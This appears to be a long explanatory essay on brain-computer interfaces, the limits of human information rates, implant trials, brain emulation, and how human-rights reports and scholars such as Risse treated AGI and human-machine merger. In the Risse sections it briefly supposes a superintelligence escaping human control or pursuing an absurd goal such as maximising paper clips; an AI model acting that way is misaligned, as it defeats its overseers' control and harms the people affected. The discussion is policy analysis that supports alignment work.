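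A competent chess player with a laptop could once beat both grandmasters and far more powerful computers, and defenders of implants used to cite this in support of their case. But those players used a keyboard rather than an implant, and chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Bostrom's medical objection may weaken over time, because surgeons can make the operation safer by treating patients before any healthy person volunteers. Musk favours this order and would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years at minimal risk. But he also wants to enable paralysed patients to communicate faster than healthy people do.

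### Ten bits per second

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute this. They collected measurements from nearly a century of research and found that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion.

Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits per second.

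Slow fingers do not explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, and then took slightly longer than that to make the moves. If hand speed set the limit, solving should have taken far longer than memorising.

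The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages. Even 39 is far below the megabit per second that Musk forecasts. At one bit per character, a megabit per second would be 200,000 words every second, or about two novels. A device might transmit that much, but nobody could compose it that fast. By Musk's own figures, an AI working at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster than the person.

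Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate their own mental speed because being able to think any one of a thousand things in the next second feels like being able to think them all at once.

According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, estimates one such rate at about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints that each have ten possible positions and are sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂(10) × 10). This calculation assumes that each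 sample is independent of the last, but an elbow that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, so the true figure must be lower.

Paradromics makes a better point about what patients want. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few spoken words, and that a computer could describe a scene to a blind person, but hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. An implant that restores sight or lets someone feel their own grip needs a high data rate, even if the person makes only a few decisions per second. This is a good reason to build fast implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's argument about keeping pace with AI.

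Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that an implant that skips speech and reads thoughts directly may pick up words that a person considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. Someone has to decide which words count as a message. A faster decoder would give the user more candidates to approve, which takes time. It would also expose more that the user never meant to share, which is a problem for privacy law. But Jiang accepts that the existing measurements all come from people using natural bodies, so researchers have not ruled out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings.

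Pictures might be an exception. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) quotes Vikash Gilja, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who believes Musk imagines sending a mental image straight into another person's cortex. A photograph contains far more data than a sentence, but it is less clear that a mental image does, because people also overestimate how much detail they see. A reader who stares at one letter on this page can identify only a few letters on either side.

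### Adding processing to the brain

Musk's proposals go beyond a fast connection between brain and computer. In 2016, as Digital Trends reported, he described "an AI layer" that would sit above the cortex and work with it, much as the cortex works with the limbic system, a set of older structures involved in emotion and drives. Kurzweil's robots would similarly connect the brain to extra digital neurons. The 10-bit limit applies to the brain as it is now, and hardware that did some of the thinking might raise it.

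A lack of neurons does not seem to be the reason people follow only one thought at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of a decision-making circuit that needs only 2,000 neurons, so hundreds of copies would fit into one square millimetre of cortex. The front part of the human brain has enough neurons to control 5,000 fruit flies. Yet even chess grandmasters consider one line of moves at a time. Nobody knows why, and until someone does, there is little reason to expect extra digital neurons to let a person follow many thoughts at once.

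The added layer could instead do most of the thinking, while the person supplied the goals. Musk suggests that humans might serve as a "source of will" for AI in this way. But a person can state a goal in a sentence and easily send it from a phone. The implant would matter only if the person also wanted to follow and check what the AI was doing, and the speed of human thought would again limit that work.

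### From nerve signals to words

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses. A fine electrode placed next to a neuron can detect these pulses, and a computer can learn which patterns occur when a patient tries to make a particular movement, even if the patient can't move. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, found that the brain of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, still had detailed patterns for the sounds of speech years after she became paralysed.

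The most thoroughly documented speech implant belongs to a 45-year-old man with ALS. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues followed him for nearly two years and reported the results in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic voice modelled on his old one can read them aloud. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand. The software keeps adjusting because the signals drift over time.

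An implant can also send signals into the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, and some epilepsy implants deliver a pulse when they detect an approaching seizure. Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulation gave a user a sense of touch and improved the user's control of a robotic arm.

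Writing detailed information into the nervous system is harder. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that, after decades of work on retinal implants, all the patients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. A newer implant did better in a trial published in 2025, in which 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read substantially more letters on an eye chart. That device replaces lost light-sensing cells and leaves the rest of the visual system to interpret the signals, whereas Kurzweil's robots would have to exchange signals directly with the cortex.

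Speech implants currently work in only one direction. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of the field, they do not stimulate the brain to give the user feedback. The user reads the words on a screen, as anyone else would.

### What patients have achieved

Implants now let patients communicate much faster than when they had to pick out letters with a cursor. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives the speeds for cursor typing and for imagined handwriting, in which a patient pictures writing each letter with a pen. The speech results come from Willett and colleagues, the deep brain stimulation review, and Card and colleagues. The bit rates below assume one bit per character and five characters per word, with no deduction for errors.

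| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor typing | 8 | 0.7 | Speed counts correct characters only |
| Imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 | 94% of characters before autocorrection |
| Attempted speech, 2023 (Willett and colleagues) | 62 | 5 | 76% of words |
| Attempted speech, another patient | 78 | 6.5 | 75% of words |
| Attempted speech at home, 2026 | 56 | 5 | Over 99% of words in prompted tests |
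| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 | |

The fastest patient reached about half the speed of ordinary speech, with a quarter of the words wrong. No result comes close to exceeding what a healthy speaker can do. The implants read the movements a patient attempts, so the patient still has to form each word.

The headline speed and accuracy figures for the man with ALS also come from different conditions. He averaged 56 words a minute in daily life. In tests where he read sentences from a screen, accuracy was above 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. It was 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently, at about 50 words a minute. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct and corrected another 13% himself. He rated 26% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong.

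This is still a remarkable improvement for someone who can barely speak. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, talked with his family and friends, and kept a full-time job. Wires pass through his skin to computers on a cart, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. His cursor control reached 2.9 bits per second in a test where he selected squares on a grid. That figure can't be compared directly with the speech rates, because the next square, unlike the next letter, can't be guessed.

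Better AI accounts for part of the recent progress. When Willett and colleagues reprocessed their recordings with an improved language model, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 17.4%. Card and colleagues got their best accuracy after switching to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Adding electrodes also helps. In Willett and colleagues' data, doubling the number cut errors by about 43%. AI is already speeding up work on brain interfaces, but mostly by extracting more accurate words from the same brain signals.

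Implants can last for years. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without major technical failures, though it was a much simpler device that turned attempted hand movements into clicks. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found only 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. All of the patients had ALS, a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury, so the studies provide little evidence of how healthy people would fare.

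### Neuralink, Synchron and Merge Labs

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes the operation on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the area of his brain that controls movement. The implant is about the size of a quarter and sends its signals wirelessly, so no wires pass through his skin. He can browse the web and play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go.

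Only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working by August 2024, according to Musk, after many of the threads had pulled back from the brain. Musk said about 400 were providing signals in the second patient. He hoped for ten patients by the end of that year, but Neuralink had three by January 2025. By November 2026 it had more than 30.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that people with ALS may be eligible, but that the company did not give the trial's size or length. The implant remains experimental, and even a successful trial would not automatically put it on the market. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active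 speech trial and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. These trials all aim to restore abilities patients have lost.

Synchron, based in New York, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through the jugular vein in the neck and into a large vein beside the motor cortex. Musk had mentioned the jugular as a possible route in 2016. In Synchron's US trial, six patients lived with the device for a year, and the company reported in 2024 that it had caused no deaths or permanent disability. The operation is easier, but the signal is weaker because the electrodes sit inside a blood vessel instead of next to neurons. Patients have used the device mainly for simple commands such as clicks. Synchron raised $200 million in November 2025 to prepare for its own pivotal trial. Neuralink calls its trial the first of this kind in the US, which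 suggests that Synchron's had not begun by late November 2026.

On 15 January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded. The company raised about $250 million. It plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, so that nothing has to be implanted in brain tissue, but it launched with a research programme and no results in patients. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post, treats the deal as the commercial form of Altman's 2017 essay. Altman stands to profit if people believe that they must merge with AI, which is a reason to judge his argument separately from his confidence in it.

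### Less invasive routes

Healthy people are much more likely to accept a brain interface if it doesn't require surgery. Some methods already work in people from outside the skull. In 2025 researchers at Meta used a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields to work out what volunteers, who could already type normally, were typing. On average they got about a third of the characters wrong. The scanner fills a shielded room.

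Kurzweil joined the California company Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) explains that, under the company's plan, a user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is running some experiments on mice. The cap it showed reporters was a non-working mock-up.

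The stimulation half of this plan has some support from animal research. In 2021 Kristen Kozielski and colleagues put magnetically powered particles deep into the brains of mice and changed the animals' behaviour by switching on a magnetic field, but they injected the particles rather than delivering them through the nose. Reading neurons is even harder, because a particle would have to pick up a faint electrical pulse and turn it into a signal that a cap could detect through the skull. The particles must also reach the right places, and users would need to know whether the particles ever leave the brain.

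Injectable electronics have got further in animals. In 2015 a Harvard group led by the chemist Charles Lieber rolled up a flexible electronic mesh, injected it into the brains of mice through a needle and let it unfold. In later experiments the mesh recorded from the same neurons for eight months, with little of the scarring that stiff electrodes cause. Nautilus' *Will This "Neural Lace" Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) connected this kind of device with Musk's hopes. The mesh still requires a hole in the skull and wires to carry the signals out. A related device that isn't injected has reached patients. In 2025 the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes, which surgeons slide onto the surface of the brain, for use of up to 30 days.

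The closest thing so far to Kurzweil's robots comes from Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2025 the group attached electronic devices about the width of a blood cell to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream and into an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with infrared light and stimulated nearby neurons. This shows that devices this small can reach the brain without surgery. But the researchers had caused the inflammation themselves to attract the cells, and the devices could not record anything or communicate with a computer.

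Steerable robots are still much too big for the job. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich used magnets to guide drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsules were nearly 2 millimetres wide, more than 200 times the width of a red blood cell. An American team built light-powered robots with onboard computers, but these were about 0.3 millimetres long and swam in laboratory dishes. None of these devices has connected a human brain to a computer.

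### Copying a whole brain

Uploading would require a brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain does. Progress has come mainly from mapping how neurons connect. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but almost forty years later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

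The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model from the fly's wiring diagram and used it to predict which neurons would respond when a fly tasted sugar. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. The model treated all neurons as nearly identical and could not learn, so it captured some of the fly's reflexes rather than the mind of a particular fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

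Researchers have mapped only tiny samples of mammal brains. In 2025, a large American project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with more than 500 million connections, along with recordings of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. The year before, a team from Harvard and Google had mapped a similar amount of human cortex, using tissue that surgeons had removed during an epilepsy operation. The images of the human tissue took most of a year to capture and filled 1.4 petabytes.

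A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging the whole brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes of data and take one microscope roughly a million years. A million microscopes could do it in about a year, if technicians could first preserve and slice an entire brain without losing any connections. The process destroys the tissue, so the old question of whether the upload was the same person would remain.

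The finished model might be far smaller than the images. Zheng and Meister calculate that about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 50 terabytes, could record the strength of every connection in a human brain. They add that a person who memorised at a memory champion's pace, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. But a technician cannot scan only those 4 gigabytes, because nobody knows how the brain stores them.

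Computing power may or may not be a problem, depending on how much detail the model needs. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) that a model of simplified neurons would need about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which the largest supercomputers can now perform. They estimated 10²² if the model also had to include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ if it had to include the cell's chemistry. The worm and fly results do not yet show which level of detail is enough.

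More capable AI would help with some of this work. Software already traces most of the neurons in the images, and people correct its mistakes, so better software would save a lot of labour. AI might also design faster microscopes and propose better models of how neurons learn. But to test those models, researchers would need recordings from living brains that show how connections change over months or years. They have almost no such recordings of single connections in human brains.

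## 2017–2021: Human-rights reports leave the singularity out

Several of the reports that shaped human-rights work on AI appeared in 2018, when Neuralink had not yet operated on a patient and chatbots were still clumsy. Three of them discuss AGI in no more than a few sentences, which place it far in the future and don't mention people merging with machines.

### Kaye and the sources behind "still-distant"

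In 2018, David Kaye was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, his report to the General Assembly, Kaye (2018) wrote that popular culture often suggests society is heading towards AGI, which he described as "a still-distant capability (the 'singularity')" for a computer to approximate or surpass human intelligence in many domains. For the foreseeable future, he expected advances in narrow AI, such as voice assistants, online translation and self-driving cars.

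Kaye treats "singularity" as another name for AGI. By that definition, the singularity would arrive with the first computer that roughly matched people across many fields, even if the computer never improved itself and society changed little. Vinge and Kurzweil both used the word for something far more drastic.

Kaye's footnote cites *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper by the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International that distinguishes AGI from the singularity. It defines the singularity as a period of runaway technological growth that AGI could, in theory, set off. The paper says "this" is "at the very least, decades away, if not entirely implausible", where "this" could mean either AGI or the runaway growth. Kaye removes the ambiguity by treating the two as one thing, and he leaves out the suggestion that the whole idea might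 be implausible.

The two groups in turn cite *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi argued that "true AI" is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it and people understand very little about their own brains. He compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people imagine monsters when they could turn on the light. He thought both the "Church of Singularitarians" and the "AItheists", who don't believe in true AI, were mistaken.

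Floridi's argument does not support an estimate of "decades", because nobody can say how long the work will take without knowing how to begin. He also gives ignorance of the brain as a main reason for doubt, but this has not held developers back since. Kaye's description "still-distant" therefore had little support even in 2018, and the progress of the past two years has made it look even less justified.

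Kaye also wrote that humans always determine how AI's outputs are applied and used, which was another reason to concentrate on narrow AI, although he did not present it as one. This reasonably described software that ranked posts in a newsfeed, and it kept attention on the people and companies who could be held to account. It is less accurate for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

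### Access Now and the White House estimate

*Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report for the digital-rights group Access Now, reached a similar conclusion from a different source. Lindsey Andersen, its lead author, wrote that researchers did not expect AGI "for at least decades", based on an assessment published by a White House technology committee in October 2016.

The committee was endorsing what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, but it also noted that experts' dates for AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It warned that the field had a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. Andersen left out the range of dates, the earliest of which was only twelve years away when she wrote.

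In a survey from the same year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast showed a similar spread, with a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. "At least decades" was a fair summary of the middle of expert opinion but a poor guide to planning, because a one-in-ten chance of a change that large within a decade deserves some preparation.

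The White House committee had a better argument for not dwelling on the date. It said governments should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It thought they could best prepare by dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on more capable systems.

If the committee was right, a human-rights analyst could ignore the singularity without predicting when it would come. But that reasoning holds only if the same measures address both sets of problems. A rule that makes credit scores fairer does little to prepare a country for an AI that its developers can't control, or for implants that employers expect their staff to have.

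Andersen did not rule out looking ahead. She covered "current and foreseeable uses" of AI and recommended more funding for research into future abuses.

### Reports that did not need a date

Raso and colleagues examined six existing uses of AI: risk scores in criminal justice, credit scores, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay grading. They found that AI affected privacy more than any other right. They also warned that a system can be both accurate and unfair, because accurate data may reflect past injustices.

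None of these findings depends on when AGI arrives. If someone had built AGI in 2019, a court that used a biased risk score in 2018 would still have treated defendants unfairly. The researchers compared conditions before and after AI was introduced partly because they thought optimists and pessimists were both making extreme claims about how much it was changing people's lives.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, commissioned a study of who should be responsible for harm caused by digital technologies. Yeung's draft, *A Study of the Implications of Advanced Digital Technologies* (2018), concluded that those who develop, deploy and profit from these technologies must bear responsibility for their risks and consequences. She also wanted states to have mechanisms that prevent violations as well as respond to them.

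Yeung asks about responsibility under the European Convention on Human Rights. A lawyer could ask the same question about an AGI or a brain implant as easily as about a credit score. Yeung's abstract does not mention AGI.

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, published a report on AI and the right to privacy, which the Human Rights Council had requested. It examines policing and border control, public services, employment and the management of information online. Bachelet called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law.

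Her subject, like Yeung's, did not require her to take a position on AGI or merger. But her moratorium depends on how dangerous a system is to people's rights, not on which technology it uses. If a company sold an AI-controlled implant that exposed its users' thoughts, the same reasoning would apply.

### Stated and unstated reasons

The authors state some of their reasons for concentrating on present-day AI. Others are inferences from how they work.

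| Reason | Stated or inferred | Does faster AI progress weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is a long way off | Stated by ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, Kaye and Andersen | Yes, for AGI |
| The author's mandate sets the topic | Kaye states it for his choice of examples; inferred for AGI | No |
| An analysis needs a victim and a duty-bearer | Inferred from the methods of Raso and colleagues and from the question Yeung asks | Only if it produces identifiable harm |
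| AI in use has effects that researchers can detect | Stated by Raso and colleagues | Only when people start using the new systems |
| The real problems lie in everyday use | Stated by ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International | Not by itself |

The authors' most common stated reason for leaving the singularity out was that AGI was far off, and later events have weakened that reason more than any other. None of their three statements about timing gives an estimate for brain robots or uploading, so faster AI progress does not show that the authors were wrong to leave those out.

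ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International push the argument from everyday use too far. After describing surveillance, profiling and threats to free expression, they conclude that the threat from AI "thus" does not take the form of a superintelligent machine dominating humanity. But the existence of these dangers is not evidence that the other is absent. They could more easily defend the modest claim that a campaign group with limited money should first help the people AI is already harming. A separate dispute arose a few years later over whether talk of remote dangers also distracts governments from present ones.

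Kaye's mandate explains why he wrote about the ranking and removal of posts, but a UN mandate does not prevent an expert from examining future technology. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on testing and producing weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He did so even though he reported that no state had yet deployed fully autonomous ones. Heyns could describe what the weapons would do, which states might build them, and how they would threaten the right to life.

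The merging of humans with machines might have fallen within Kaye's mandate, since a device that changed a person's thoughts could interfere with freedom of opinion. It is more likely absent because there was nothing concrete to examine.

The need for a duty-bearer is a weaker reason for leaving out AGI than for leaving out the merging of humans with machines. In April 2018, the same month that ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International published their paper, OpenAI published a charter saying it would try to build AGI. An analyst could therefore already name an organisation working on AGI, although not the people it might harm.

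### When the law requires action before harm

Human-rights law sometimes requires a state to act before anyone is hurt, and courts have set out how likely and imminent the harm must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, shot and wounded him, and killed his father. The family argued that the police had failed to act on warnings.

The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or people from someone else's crime, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The family lost on this point because they could not identify a decisive moment when the police should have recognised such a risk.

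In 2018 nobody could have named a person whose life AGI or a brain robot was about to endanger, so the *Osman* test alone gave the reports no legal reason to discuss either technology. But the Court developed that test for police deciding whether to protect someone from a criminal, and states have wider duties when an activity is dangerous in itself.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a 1993 methane explosion at a rubbish tip beside an Istanbul slum, which killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas nearly two years earlier. The Court found a violation, although nobody could have predicted which residents would die. It also held that states must have rules for licensing and supervising dangerous activities. A lawyer could apply this reasoning to an AI laboratory or an implant trial, because a regulator can inspect both, but it hardly applies to a robot that nobody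 is building.

In October 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted a broader standard in General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life. Under it, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private people and companies, and a state can break this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee also told states that study or develop new weapons to consider the effect on the right to life, giving autonomous weapons as an example. General comments carry considerable weight, but they do not bind states as a treaty does.

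When Kaye predicted narrow AI "for the foreseeable future", he was describing what he expected to happen. The Committee's standard is different, because a state may have to prepare for a threat that it does not expect if the threat is likely enough. A city should plan for a flood that has a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. Researchers in Grace's survey gave the same chance to machines that could outdo people at every task, so AGI was arguably foreseeable in 2018. But the Committee's standard concerns foreseeable threats to life, and it was much less clear how AGI would kill anyone or what a government should do to prevent that.

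In a 2019 decision, the Committee considered how soon a predicted harm might occur. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, argued that New Zealand had endangered his life by deporting him there, since rising seas could make the islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee took the danger seriously but found no violation, partly because that period gave Kiribati time to protect its people with other countries' help.

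By Kurzweil's own dates, his brain robots are now roughly as far away as the harm from rising seas, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Someone who complained today that a government was violating their rights by failing to prepare for the robots would almost certainly lose.

*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) offers more support to people who want rights law to deal with long-term dangers. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four other women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The country had missed an earlier emissions target and had not set an adequate limit on its future emissions. The Court held that states must adopt and apply rules capable of reducing the existing and potentially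 irreversible future effects of climate change.

This ruling suggests that rights law can handle a harm that has many causes and whose effects stretch over decades. But the Court rejected the complaints of the four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough to make them victims. It allowed the association's complaint because of special features of climate change, so it may not treat other long-term dangers the same way.

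The judges could also rely on a large body of agreed science, harm that had already begun, and targets for reducing it. No such evidence exists for merger. Advanced AI is a stronger candidate because governments now have test results and warnings from developers, but they still have no agreed estimate of how much harm it will do, or anything comparable to a limit on emissions.

All these tests determine when a state has broken the law. They do not restrict what UN experts or campaign groups may study, and both often try to change the law before anyone could win a case. The law therefore helps explain why the 2018 reports concentrated on harms with identifiable victims, but it did not require them to leave out AGI.

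### Risse's case for a longer view

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse (2018) thought human-rights scholars should start on the long-term questions straight away, even though he accepted in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* that superhuman machines might never exist or might be hundreds of years off. Human rights rest on the idea that human life deserves a kind of protection that other forms of life do not. Machines that were conscious, or more intelligent than people, would call that idea into question.

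Risse (2019), in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, divides the subject into three periods. The short term covers what technology is already doing to rights, for which he recommends the report by Raso and colleagues. In the medium term, technology has transformed society, but machines do not yet have interests that people must respect for the machines' own sake. In the long term, machines may have such interests, and he places cyborgs, uploaded brains and the singularity in this period. He notes that the division between the medium and long term may be more analytical than chronological.

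Risse also answered engineers who said they were "nowhere near" general AI. He wrote that they meant nowhere near it with current technology, and that a breakthrough could quickly change how things were done. Events since 2019 have supported him on this.

Risse bases his most practical argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Companies that follow the principles have to ask which potential impacts of their work are most severe, who is most vulnerable and how victims could obtain a remedy. He concludes that developers must already work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human values.

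The Principles support him more strongly than he says. They cover potential as well as actual harm, and their commentary advises companies to begin assessing risks as early as possible in a new activity. Companies that must prioritize should first prevent the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. The loss of human control over a superintelligent machine would fit both descriptions.

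But the commentary also says that companies should try to understand "specific impacts on specific people" in a specific setting. A developer can do this for a model it is training by testing the model and finding out who will use it, but it can do much less for a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to build. On merging humans with machines, the argument applies to a company such as Neuralink and the patients in its trials, but nobody has a duty under it to assess the capillary robots that Kurzweil imagines.

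Risse wants work on alignment to start early, before anyone builds a superintelligence, because nobody knows what it would value. David Hume held that reason does not determine anyone's goals. If so, a superintelligence might have an absurd goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Immanuel Kant thought that a rational being contradicts itself if it treats other rational beings merely as tools, so a superintelligence might behave better than people do. Risse also considers Thomas Hobbes's idea that beings who fear one another will accept a common authority. Several superintelligences might do that, but their arrangement would not necessarily protect humans.

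Risse favoured human rights as the standard for alignment because they already have wide support and people around the world have adapted them to local cultures. Some AI researchers regard this as ethical imperialism and would prefer machines to learn values from people everywhere. Risse also doubted that China, which he expected to be a leading producer of AI, would take a human-rights approach.

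His strongest reason for acting early is that engineers will make the important choices whether or not human-rights experts take part. He wanted the two groups to work together "so the future is not created without the human-rights community". Experts who wait for documented harm may find that developers have already settled how a system works, who controls it and whose interests it serves. This is a good argument for studying AGI even if its arrival date is uncertain, but a weaker one for studying uploading, because nobody knows how to do it and engineers so far have few design choices to make.

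### Who would count as human?

Risse comes closest to the merger claim when he imagines machines with organic parts and humans who enhance themselves with artificial ones. He suggests that the distinction between humans and non-humans might then erode, and that ideas about personhood might change if people could store a digitised brain on a computer, much as clinics now store embryos.

This point concerns who has rights, which the legal tests for future harm don't address. Under the Universal Declaration, "all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights". An upload has not been born and may not be a human being. If a company deleted one to save electricity, a court would have to decide whether the company had killed someone or erased a file, and existing treaties give no clear answer.

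Cyborgs raise a much smaller problem. Risse defines them as organic beings with artificial parts and treats them as a long-term prospect, but by that definition anyone with a pacemaker is already a cyborg. So is Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, and nobody doubts that he is a human being with full human rights. The difficulty begins only when so little of the biological brain is left that people disagree about whether the original person has survived.

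Risse also points out that a machine might not need consciousness to have legal standing. Companies are not conscious, yet they can own property and commit crimes. Lawmakers could give an upload similar status, letting it own a house or sign a contract before philosophers agreed on whether it had experiences. But that status would not be enough for an upload that could suffer, because it does not include a right not to be tortured.

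Risse developed these questions with the political scientist Steven Livingston in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (Livingston and Risse 2019). They consider the next three decades, which include Kurzweil's date of 2045. They concentrate on AGI and ask what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible. But they treat AGI as if it entailed something like superintelligence, whereas Chalmers thought that the move from human-level AI to superintelligence needed its own argument.

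Their sources include a news story about a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who surfed the internet and ordered a pizza "with his mind". This is weak evidence that people are merging with machines, because the student's headset detects faint electrical signals in the face and jaw when the wearer silently forms words, and does not read the brain.

Risse writes that there are more immediate problems than the intelligent machines of the future, and the abstract of the Human Rights Quarterly version calls the long-term prospect "highly speculative". He expects growing inequality to threaten rights sooner. Landowners needed tenants and factory owners needed workers and customers, but people who own data and algorithms may be able to grow rich without most of the population. He also argues in his 2019 paper that societies would be better prepared to accept machines as members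 if they first did more to include all their people.

### The Council of Europe on the "augmented" human being

A year before Risse's first paper, European politicians discussed the boundary between people and machines without relying on AGI. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments, and its culture and science committee asked the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut to write a report. In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, Le Déaut (2017) argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were converging. Engineers were learning to alter living things, and machines were acquiring abilities that people associate with life, such as learning and self-repair.

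Le Déaut noted that working brain–computer interfaces already existed. He said medicine had moved from the "treated" human being to the "repaired" one, and he thought the "augmented" human being was coming. He wanted human-rights law to consider all "intimate technologies", including deep brain stimulation inside the body, social media that mediate between people, and robots that imitate people.

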